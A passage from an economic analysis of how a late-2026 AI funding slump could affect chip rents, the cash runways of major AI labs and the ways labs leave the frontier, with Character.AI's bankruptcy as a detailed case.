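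So far, the evidence from 2026 goes against the estimate of one to three years. Four years after its September 2022 release, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to 정's Korean article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). That was about 70% of the rent for its successor, the H200, and about half the rent for the newer B200. Rents vary a lot by source and by month. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions and $3.53 for advertised offers. By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

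Older chips are still earning money. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In late 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still fully used, KEYT reported. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but CoreWeave's customers are committing their own money to use the older chips.

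Open-weight models are one reason for the demand, because companies can run them on older chips for everyday tasks. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it isn't neutral either.

All these figures come from a period when new chips were scarce, and customers who couldn't get the latest ones rented older ones instead. They show that a four-year-old chip can still do valuable work, but they don't show what it would rent for if demand collapsed.

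If old chips hold their value, newcomers can't buy them cheaply. H100 rents rose even as Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value. Some analysts cited by 星島日報 think tight credit may be behind the higher rents, which would make sense if companies that couldn't borrow to buy new chips were renting old ones. A bust that began with lenders could therefore leave compute expensive. If the bust began with disappointing demand for AI instead, compute would become cheap, but a new lab would have trouble finding customers.

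Compute would be expensive for a newcomer even if chips became cheap. Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and renting that many at $2.74 an hour each would cost roughly $29 billion a year. If a bust halved the rent, a newcomer would still need more than $14 billion a year to match what Anthropic had in 2025. That much compute might be enough for a good follower, especially one that started from an open-weight model, but probably not for a new frontier lab.

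Kshirsagar's conclusion is therefore better supported than his estimate of chip lifetimes. Old chips still have considerable value, but newcomers would struggle to compete at the frontier with them. He thinks one asset, open-weight models, could survive a bust and help newcomers. Published parameters don't wear out, although newer models surpass them.

Data centre buildings and power connections would also outlast the chips. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud and continue research that companies stop funding. A government could buy the sites cheaply in a crash, but it would soon have to pay for new chips.

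### Wheeler's argument

Without such a plan, the most likely buyers are companies that are already large. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like the railways' could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The piece was published in November, as AI shares were falling.

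History mostly supports his view, since all three earlier busts ended in greater concentration, and so does the discount-rate example. When capital becomes more expensive, a loss-making lab can become worthless to its investors while a profitable company loses only some of its market value. The profitable company can then take over the lab's staff, models and chip contracts for much less than they cost to build up.

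Two things could weaken the effect. The hyperscalers are already spending most of their operating profits on AI, so a bust that hurt their own businesses would leave them less money for acquisitions. Regulators could also block a purchase by a direct rival, but that wouldn't save a lab that had run out of money. If the lab closed, its customers would probably move to the same few companies.

Regulators would therefore have more influence if they decided before a bust which buyers they would accept and how a failing lab could keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Such rules would have little effect on a young industry while capital was plentiful, which would answer much of Beraja and Buera's objection to acting early. A regulator that waited until the first large lab failed might have only a few weeks to find an alternative to selling it to a hyperscaler.

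## What a fall in funding would do to today's labs

In early December 2026, investors were still putting enormous sums into AI, but they had become choosier about which labs to fund. Anthropic raised a record amount in November, while OpenAI struggled to complete a much smaller round. If money became scarce for every lab, each one's prospects would depend mostly on how well its revenue and savings covered the compute it had already promised to buy.

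### Whether funding is contracting

The data company Crunchbase tracks quarterly investment in private companies. AI companies raised $59.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and about $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to insights4vc's *AI Captured 80% of Global Venture Funding*. Figures for later quarters come from Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

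| Quarter of 2026 | All venture funding | AI companies | AI companies without five giant rounds | Rounds of $1bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $305bn | $242bn | $54bn | 14 |
| Second | $205bn | At least $143.5bn | At least $78bn | 16 |
| Third | $159bn | $102bn | $102bn | 27 |

Crunchbase put AI's share at "more than 70%" in the second quarter, so the figure for AI in that quarter is a minimum. The five giant rounds are OpenAI's $122 billion, Anthropic's $30 billion, xAI's $20 billion and the self-driving company Waymo's $16 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic's $65 billion in the second.

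AI funding fell by 58% in two quarters, but those five rounds account for the whole fall. All other AI companies together raised nearly twice as much in the third quarter as in the first. Some of that growth may come from companies that wouldn't have called themselves AI companies a year ago.

The accounting firm KPMG's separate count of venture funding in all industries shows a similar rise and fall. KPMG (2026) put the total at $128.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives $332.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion for the second, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives $170.9 billion for the third. Funding has fallen by nearly half from its peak but is still about a third higher than at the end of 2025.

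Rounds of at least $1 billion fell from 53% of all venture funding in the second quarter to about a third in the next. Fewer companies are getting funded, though. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026), which uses a different count, reports that total funding rose but the number of deals fell by almost a quarter.

None of these quarterly figures cover the autumn, when AI shares fell. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Technology shares fell again on December 4 on news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026),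 which cites The Guardian. The only autumn figure so far for private funding covers American start-ups in October, before the stock market's worst day. They raised $20.8 billion that month, 25% less than in September but 71% more than a year earlier, according to AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026).

Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks after that day. The price of $83 a share was above the range it had proposed and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a listing's initial proceeds. Trading began on November 19, and the shares rose 17%, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after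 record Wall Street listing* (2026). Venture totals don't include this money, so they understate what AI labs raised in the autumn.

### OpenAI's shortfall

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's sources blamed a disappointing response to GPT-6.2. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, so growth stopped abruptly. It could still resume. OpenAI told the Journal that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

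OpenAI also lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest reported quarter. It takes in about $12.5 billion a quarter, or $50 billion a year, so it spends roughly two dollars for every dollar it takes in.

*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already falling short in its fundraising by early November. A month later it had about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted and had postponed its listing to 2027, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026). Radar Digital is a minor site, but its report fits the better-sourced accounts. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company, and at half the price it buys 3.2%. The founders and existing shareholders could easily accept the extra dilution, so a lower price alone wouldn't endanger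 OpenAI. It would be in much more serious difficulty if investors refused to buy at any price it could accept.

How long OpenAI could last without them is hard to say, because it doesn't publish its cash balance. The $11 billion alone would cover less than three months of losses at the latest rate. If OpenAI had received all of the $122 billion from early 2026 in cash, and had lost $13.5 billion in each of the three quarters since, it would enter 2027 with about $92 billion, including the $11 billion. That would last about 20 months. But investors often pay such sums in instalments or partly as cloud credits. If only half of the $122 billion had arrived as cash, OpenAI would have about $31 billion, enough for seven months.

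These calculations leave out any cash from before 2026. They also count the whole operating loss as cash spent, although an operating loss normally includes non-cash costs such as shares given to staff.

OpenAI has less freedom to cut its costs than its losses might suggest. It has promised to buy $250 billion of compute from Microsoft and roughly $300 billion from Oracle, together eleven times its annual revenue, and training fewer models would not reduce those bills. A lab can raise revenue quickly by moving chips from research to serving customers if customers are waiting for capacity. But OpenAI's customers have not been increasing their spending, so the extra capacity might earn very little.

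### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic's commitments make its financial position much less secure than its recent losses suggest. It lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter of 2026, about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's loss, even after paying extra for short-term compute. At that rate, the $81.3 billion from its listing would last for decades.

The time its money would last if fundraising stopped is:

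years = cash / (compute + other costs − revenue)

The example below counts only the money raised in the listing, before fees. It excludes earlier savings and the financing that Amazon and Google have promised conditionally. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, in the third quarter to about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Compute cost nearly $10 billion that quarter. Given the operating loss, all other costs came to about $7.5 billion, or $30 billion a year, which the example holds constant.

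The remaining assumption is about future compute. Anthropic's commitments include about $448 billion due before the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year if spread evenly over the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026.

| Case | Revenue per year | Compute per year | Shortfall per year | $81.3bn lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays at the third-quarter level | $68bn | $40bn | $2bn | Decades |
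| Commitments fall due, revenue rises by half | $102bn | $105bn | $33bn | 2.5 years |
| Commitments fall due, revenue stays flat | $68bn | $105bn | $67bn | 15 months |
| Commitments fall due, revenue halves | $34bn | $105bn | $101bn | 10 months |

Anthropic would need revenue of about $135 billion a year to cover all of this, twice its current revenue. At the third quarter's growth rate it would get there in under six months, so a lack of investors would cause little difficulty while sales kept growing. If sales stayed flat, it would have a serious problem within about a year, even if it could easily sell shares on the stock market.

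The weakest assumption is that payments are spread evenly. They usually rise as new data centres open, so Anthropic probably owes less than $105 billion in the first year and more later. It also had money before the listing, and if all $65 billion it raised in spring were still unspent, flat revenue would exhaust its cash in a little over two years. Anthropic would be just as dependent on sales with either correction.

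Lenders have accepted some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the loans. The chip supplier Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, with its losses reportedly capped at $29 billion. The main guaranteed loans pay 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because it has no guarantee and partly because its holders are repaid last.

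Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The loans are good evidence for this, because lenders agreed to much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They are weaker evidence that finance would remain available in a slump, because most of them depend on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. A supplier that doubted future demand for chips would have less reason to guarantee more loans.

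The contracts also determine who would get the equipment. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the chip lease or arrange a sale of the chips. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centre sites, Google could take over Fluidstack's lease if the rent went unpaid. A failure at Anthropic might therefore leave Google, one of its two closest rivals, with a data centre meant for Anthropic's models.

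### Labs with a parent company

Google and Meta pay for their models mainly from advertising revenue, so they don't need to convince anyone that a lab will become profitable. But they do need outside money for part of what they are building. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Five large American technology companies borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of the year, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

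Google borrows to expand, which is much safer than borrowing to survive. If lenders withdrew, Google could delay new data centres and keep training models on the chips it already has, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe their minimum payments. A slump would hurt Google in other ways, because it holds a stake in Anthropic and sells that company a lot of compute. Even so, it is hard to imagine a plausible funding crisis that would force Google to stop making frontier models.

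Meta has the same protection but a weaker reason to continue. It has no cloud business that could rent out spare chips, and its models trail the leaders'. Shareholders might well prefer that it use a cheaper model from another developer, but they can't force it to, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Whether Meta stays near the frontier therefore depends largely on how much he thinks that is worth.

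SpaceXAI's position is more unusual because SpaceX rents compute to a rival lab. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to sell more shares, Inquisitr reports. That would cover years of training at SpaceXAI's present scale, though SpaceX also has to fund rockets and satellites. SpaceX also expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic for compute. In a slump, that rent would be worth more to SpaceX than Grok, which ranks far below Anthropic's model, so SpaceX might give more of its chips to Anthropic and fewer to Grok. If Anthropic cut back, SpaceX would lose the rent but have plenty of idle chips, so SpaceXAI could carry on training with less money behind it.

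### Chinese labs

Epoch AI's October study of Chinese AI companies found that most of them earn little because of low prices and free distribution. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese-language summary of the study, lists their revenue. The gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) are Rhodium's estimates.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue | Gross margin | Main source of money |
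|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, creator of TikTok | $4bn | Not published | Advertising and other businesses |
| Alibaba | $2.4bn | Not published | E-commerce and cloud |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8bn | About 26% | Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | About $1bn | Not published | Private investors |
| MiniMax | $0.8bn | About 18% | Hong Kong listing |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1bn | About 45% | Private investors and its founder's hedge fund |

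DeepSeek's range arises because Epoch AI's figure is higher than Rhodium's, which appears in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Rhodium puts Anthropic's margin at about 65%.

Open weights explain part of the difference. On August 26 Z.ai published the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model and began selling access to it on OpenRouter at half price. Within a day, 12 competitors were selling the same model. After 20 days there were 26, eight of them cheaper, and Z.ai's share of the model's usage on OpenRouter had dropped from 88% to 22%. Total usage of the model rose by 17% over the same period. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

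Such labs depend on investors. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, about twenty times as much as in all of 2025. This included 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in June, the largest round in AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026). By comparison, Z.ai lost about $680 million in 2025 and MiniMax lost an adjusted $250 million (Fortune, 2026). If each of the four labs now lost five times as much a year as Z.ai did in 2025, the $27 billion would still last about two years.

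However, prices for new shares could fall a long way. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion in eight months, and it could fall just as quickly if investors changed their minds.

State money would cushion Chinese labs against a fall in funding. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related bodies provide about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI. For chips and servers they provide 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, add 14%. The state is more heavily committed to the hardware than to the labs, which still get most of their money from private investors. Beijing could replace those investors in a slump, and the cost would be small compared with the $139 billion Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest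 in AI infrastructure this year.

Alibaba and ByteDance can fund their own labs, though that has become harder for Alibaba. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

A shortage of capital would also give Chinese labs a reason to stop giving models away. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from American cloud companies.

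### New labs

Investors still back labs with little or no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, seven of the sixteen companies that raised at least $1 billion were labs, including the British start-up Ineffable Intelligence and Jeff Bezos's Prometheus.

A new lab has few customers to lose and usually no long contracts, so it can survive a slump by spending slowly. A lab that raised $5 billion and spent $1 billion a year could go until 2031 without raising more. It could use the time to test an unusual approach. But $5 billion would pay for only about six weeks of Anthropic's compute, so the lab would need far more money as soon as the approach worked and it wanted to train a large model. A slump is dangerous to new labs mainly if it comes at that point.

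### Whether a slump would make the frontier cheaper

However, a funding shortage could make room for more labs. A lab spends so much because its rivals do, and if every lab ran short of money, each could spend less without falling behind. By the earlier formula, √(S/F), a $200 billion market has room for three labs if each has a fixed cost of $16 billion. If the shortage halved that cost and customers spent as much as before, there would be room for five.

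Slower progress would also let each model earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. Labs could cut spending, too, by dropping the least promising of their experiments and other development work for a year. Epoch AI found that, at the three companies it examined, such experiments and development work together used more of the research and development compute than final training runs did.

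The argument assumes that the labs with the most money cut back too. Google would not need to halve its budget just because OpenAI had to, and extra spending would gain it the biggest advantage over rivals during a slump. If Google kept its budget at $16 billion while the other labs cut theirs to $8 billion, those labs would save money but lose their place at the frontier.

Cheaper chips would also help some labs more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed much of their compute costs years in advance, so a fall in chip rental prices would mostly benefit labs without long-term contracts. Rental prices might not fall at all, since they rose during this autumn's sell-off.

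Labs pay researchers partly in shares, so when a lab's shares lose value, it has to offer more cash or lose people to companies whose shares have held up. This makes hiring more expensive for the lab in trouble and cheaper for Google and for a new lab with $5 billion in the bank.

So the reply holds for followers and newcomers, which buy compute as they need it, but much less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed contracts on the assumption that the boom would continue.

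### Three scenarios

The three hypothetical scenarios below separate a loss of investors from a loss of customers. In a brief fall, AI shares lose another third of their value and recover within six months. In a period of scarce capital, nobody buys new shares in loss-making labs for two years and lenders insist on guarantees, but customers' spending keeps growing. In a collapse of demand, customers' spending on AI halves and stays at that level.

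| Lab | Brief fall in shares | Two years of scarce capital | Collapse in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stays | Stays | Stays, with a smaller budget |
| Anthropic | Stays | Stays if revenue roughly doubles | Must renegotiate its contracts |
| OpenAI | Probably stays | Needs deep cuts or a backer | Needs a backer within months |
| Meta | Stays near the frontier | Stays if Zuckerberg wants it to | Could stop |
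| SpaceXAI | Little change | May prefer to rent out chips | Loses rent from Anthropic |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Little change | Continue | Continue more slowly |
| Chinese start-ups | Little change | Continue on savings and state money | Some fail or merge |
| New labs | Little change | Continue on savings, without large models | Continue until savings run out |

A brief fall in funding probably wouldn't force out any lab. Labs raise money no more often than every few months, and one with enough cash for half a year can wait for funding to recover. OpenAI may be an exception, because on the lower estimate it has only seven months of cash, and it is already finding it hard to raise more.

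Two years of scarce capital would be much harder on OpenAI. Eight more quarters of losses at the latest rate would total $108 billion, more than even the generous estimate of $92 billion for its available funds. To make $31 billion last that long, OpenAI would have to reduce its loss to about $4 billion a quarter. It spends around $26 billion a quarter, so without new revenue it would have to cut more than a third of its costs, many of them fixed by contract, while trying to keep up with Google. Its best hope would be Microsoft, which would lose a large investment and a major customer if OpenAI failed. OpenAI might survive on Microsoft's money but lose its independence. The strict frontier would then consist of Google and Anthropic, perhaps with OpenAI as a third lab under another company's influence.

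OpenAI alone is already experiencing a mild version of this scenario, though Anthropic's listing showed that capital isn't scarce for the industry as a whole. A return to growth in early 2027 would probably end OpenAI's difficulty.

If demand collapsed, savings would matter far less. By the same formula, halving customers' spending would leave room for only two labs, one of which would be Google. With half its revenue, Anthropic could last about ten months on the assumptions above. Its suppliers could demand full payment, but they would do better to accept half the rent than to force a bankruptcy, because no one else would rent the chips in such a market. Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore both continue, on terms that gave their creditors a large say in how they were run.

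A collapse in funding could strengthen Chinese labs relative to American ones. Moonshot is only about three months behind the best closed models, and its costs are far lower. If American labs had to halve their training budgets while Beijing kept supporting Chinese labs, one of the Chinese labs could catch up because the frontier was advancing more slowly.

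## How labs leave the frontier

A lab that can no longer afford frontier training usually still has researchers, technology or customers that another company wants, so it rarely just closes. It can give up training large models, join a larger company, go bankrupt or sign a license-and-hire deal, in which a large firm hires the lab's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company.

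| Route | Staff | Models | Investors | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up large-scale training | Training researchers often leave | The lab adapts other developers' models | Keep their shares | Keep the product |
| License-and-hire deal | Leaders and chosen researchers move | Both companies can use them | Often receive much of the fee | Stay with a weakened company |
| Absorption | Most join the new owner | The new owner controls them | Receive cash or shares | Depend on the new owner's plans |
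| Bankruptcy | Many leave before the sale | Go to the winning bidder | Come after creditors, and often get nothing | Lose the service unless a buyer keeps it running |

A lab can take several of these routes in turn. Character.AI took three of them in little more than two years.

### Giving up large-scale training

The Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models in early 2025. Some of its training staff moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling software built around DeepSeek's models to businesses. It kept operating for its customers and investors with much lower costs, but any other software firm could build on DeepSeek's models too.

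Open-weight models make it more attractive for a lab to stop training frontier models and build on someone else's. In the earlier model of a shakeout, a small lab leaves once the expected value of staying falls below zero. If it could make a decent profit using someone else's free model, it should leave sooner, because staying has to be worth more than that profit. Coming back is difficult, since the lab has lost its training team and the cost of a frontier model has risen in the meantime.

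### License-and-hire deals

The large company pays for a nonexclusive licence, so the start-up can keep using its own technology. It also offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants, and the start-up agrees not to sue over their departure. According to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese-language study of 914 AI companies, the fee usually goes to investors first. Employees who stay behind and later investors bear more of the risk.

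Inflection was the first prominent lab to leave the frontier. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start it in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion the next year to build large models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Inflection released a model it described as close to GPT-4. Later that month Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million. Inflection survived under new management and turned to business customers.

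Adept, founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers to build AI agents, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and about two-thirds of the staff, and reportedly paid about $330 million for a licence. Adept left the frontier because of expected costs, well before it ran out of money. It said its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to raising money for models. It kept a small team working on agents for businesses.

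Later deals were much larger. The payments below are reported figures, mostly from Huxiu.

| Start-up | Large company | Year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | 2024 | $650m |
| Adept | Amazon | 2024 | $330m |
| Character.AI | Google | 2024 | $2.7bn |
| Windsurf | Google | 2025 | $2.4bn |
| Groq | Nvidia | 2025 | $20bn |
| Poolside | Nvidia | 2026 | $6bn |

Groq designs chips and Windsurf makes a coding tool, but the other four trained their own large models. Poolside, which built models for programming, is the clearest new case in 2026. The start-up left behind often struggles. Windsurf sold itself to Cognition, another coding company, soon after Google hired its leaders, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

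For the buyer, the deal is quicker than an acquisition and leaves unwanted products behind. However, the people it pays for can leave again.

### Absorption by a larger company

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a share swap that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. This gave xAI's shareholders about a fifth of the combined company, and Grok remained available to its users. When SpaceX listed in June, the former xAI shareholders had shares with a public market price instead of a stake in a loss-making private lab.

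Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 others in 2023, and Huxiu found that all 11 had left by March 2026. Several left long before the merger, so it can't explain most of the departures.

The purchase left one fewer independent lab, but it hardly changed the number of people deciding what large labs do, because Musk already controlled both firms. It did change how the lab competes for money inside the company. The lab now has to justify its use of chips against the rent that Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute.

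### Character.AI from founding to auction

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021 to build their own language models and let people chat with invented characters. By March 2023 the company was valued at more than $1 billion but had no revenue, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

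In August 2024 Google hired both founders of Character.AI and dozens of their colleagues, and took a nonexclusive licence to its technology. The deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, paid out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, so those who had invested in 2023 more than doubled their money. Character.AI then stopped developing its own large models and adapted open-weight ones. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, argues that Google gutted the company and got little for it, since co-founder Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI after less than two years. This is too harsh on Google, because Shazeer helped lead Gemini in that time and Google is now one of the three frontier labs.

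Character.AI found new income from advertising, but not enough. Its monthly users fell from 20 million in February 2025, according to PYMNTS, to the roughly 12 million it reported in October 2026. Disney hired its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026. Character.AI had 86 employees at the end of that month, and by mid-October 66 of them had accepted jobs at Disney (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Eighteen were still on the payroll, six of them on the safety team.

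The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12 under Chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Disney had agreed to make the opening bid, known as a stalking horse bid, which sets a minimum for others to beat. It offered $20 million for a permanent, nonexclusive licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims. Disney ended up with most of the staff and a licence, much as Google had two years earlier, for less than a hundredth of what Google paid.

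Disney did not want Character.AI's app, and Character.AI warned that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). At an auction on December 1, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the brand, apps and models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International (2026) reports that about $24.7 million of that is cash. The buyer is a shell company formed in November and owned by a venture fund, Octave Fund I (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). A judge still has to approve both sales at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

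The two bids total about $52 million, roughly 2% of what Google paid in 2024. Creditors are paid before shareholders, and Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It also had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy, so shareholders could still recover something, depending on how much the bankruptcy costs.

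Character.ai's customers had little say in its sale. The company did not treat its roughly 163 million current and past users as creditors and planned to notify them through blog posts and links in the app, according to *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026). About 21 million accounts go to the new owner with their chat histories, although the company says accounts of users under 18 will not. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft sale contract, though the judge could still add them to the order approving the sale.

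### Lawsuits or compute bills

Character.AI publicly blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but in its court filings it put much more weight on costs. Colin Adams, who became chief executive after Anand left, gave the main figures in a sworn declaration. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) report different parts of the declaration, with Bot Mutiny relying on the news site 404 Media.

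| | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Compute, 2025 | $10.0m |
| Compute, January–August 2026 | $7.0m |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5m |
| Revenue, August 2026 only | $5.3m |
| Operating loss, August 2026 only | $8–9m |

Character.AI halved its compute bill by moving to cheaper chips and giving up its own large models. Monthly revenue also grew, from $0.6 million in subscriptions in January 2024 to $2.8 million in subscriptions and $2.5 million in advertising in August 2026. Even at its peak, revenue was less than the cost of compute alone. The app's 12 million monthly users spent an average of two hours a day on it. Each user cost about 58 cents a month in compute and brought in about 44 cents.

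Compute and salaries together came to about $9.5 million a month. If August was close to the average, these two expenses alone would have produced a loss of about $4 million that month. The other $4–5 million of the loss came from everything else, including marketing, outside suppliers and legal costs. Lawsuits therefore directly caused at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably much less, since insurers reimbursed some of the settlements. Koebler's (2026) summary of the filings, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, likewise describes the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

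The lawsuits probably did more damage by driving away investors. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with the app's chatbots, sued Character.AI, both founders and Google. Other families also sued, and the companies had settled several cases by January 2026. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders too. From October 2025 Character.AI restricted, then ended, open-ended chats for users under 18, who had helped make it popular. Its loss of $8–9 million a month was small for an AI start-up, and a company with growing revenue could normally have raised money to cover it. In 2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding at a valuation of around $1 billion. A year later its revenue had roughly doubled, but it could not find enough money to continue.

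Compute bills made the company dependent on investors, and the lawsuits helped deter them. Google was also a defendant, which shows that buying a licence from a start-up instead of acquiring it doesn't reliably protect the buyer from the start-up's legal trouble.

### Whether most failed AI companies are absorbed

Huxiu's study concludes that larger companies have absorbed most failed AI companies for four decades. Its figures group companies by the year they left:

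| Year of exit | Exits | Share acquired or merged |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 25 | 60% |
| 2010–2019 | 35 | 83% |
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 77% |
| Since 2023 | 97 | 70% |

Together these make up about 72% of 188 exits. But the figures include every company that left, and some start-ups sell themselves because they are doing well, so the share of failures that end in absorption could be much lower. The researchers looked for companies that mattered in their day, using industry rankings, stock exchange lists and databases of dead companies. Small firms that closed quietly are less likely to appear in these sources, which would further inflate the share absorbed. The study is good evidence that prominent AI companies usually leave by being absorbed, but weak evidence about what happens to companies that fail.

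By the study's count, six labs have left the frontier, and all six were absorbed. This does not establish that labs are absorbed more often than other recent exits, because even if both had the same 70% rate, six out of six would happen about one time in eight. With so few cases, the result also depends on how each exit is classified, and Character.AI could count as absorbed by Google in 2024 or as bankrupt in 2026.

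The study is more convincing on how absorption has changed. When Symbolics, a maker of specialised AI computers, went bankrupt in 1993, its remaining value lay in patents, equipment and customer lists. A finance company bought its assets two years later for about $535,000, and shareholders got nothing. Today, rivals will pay hundreds of millions of dollars to hire a failing lab's researchers, so the lab's investors do best by selling before those researchers leave.

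### How merger law treats these deals

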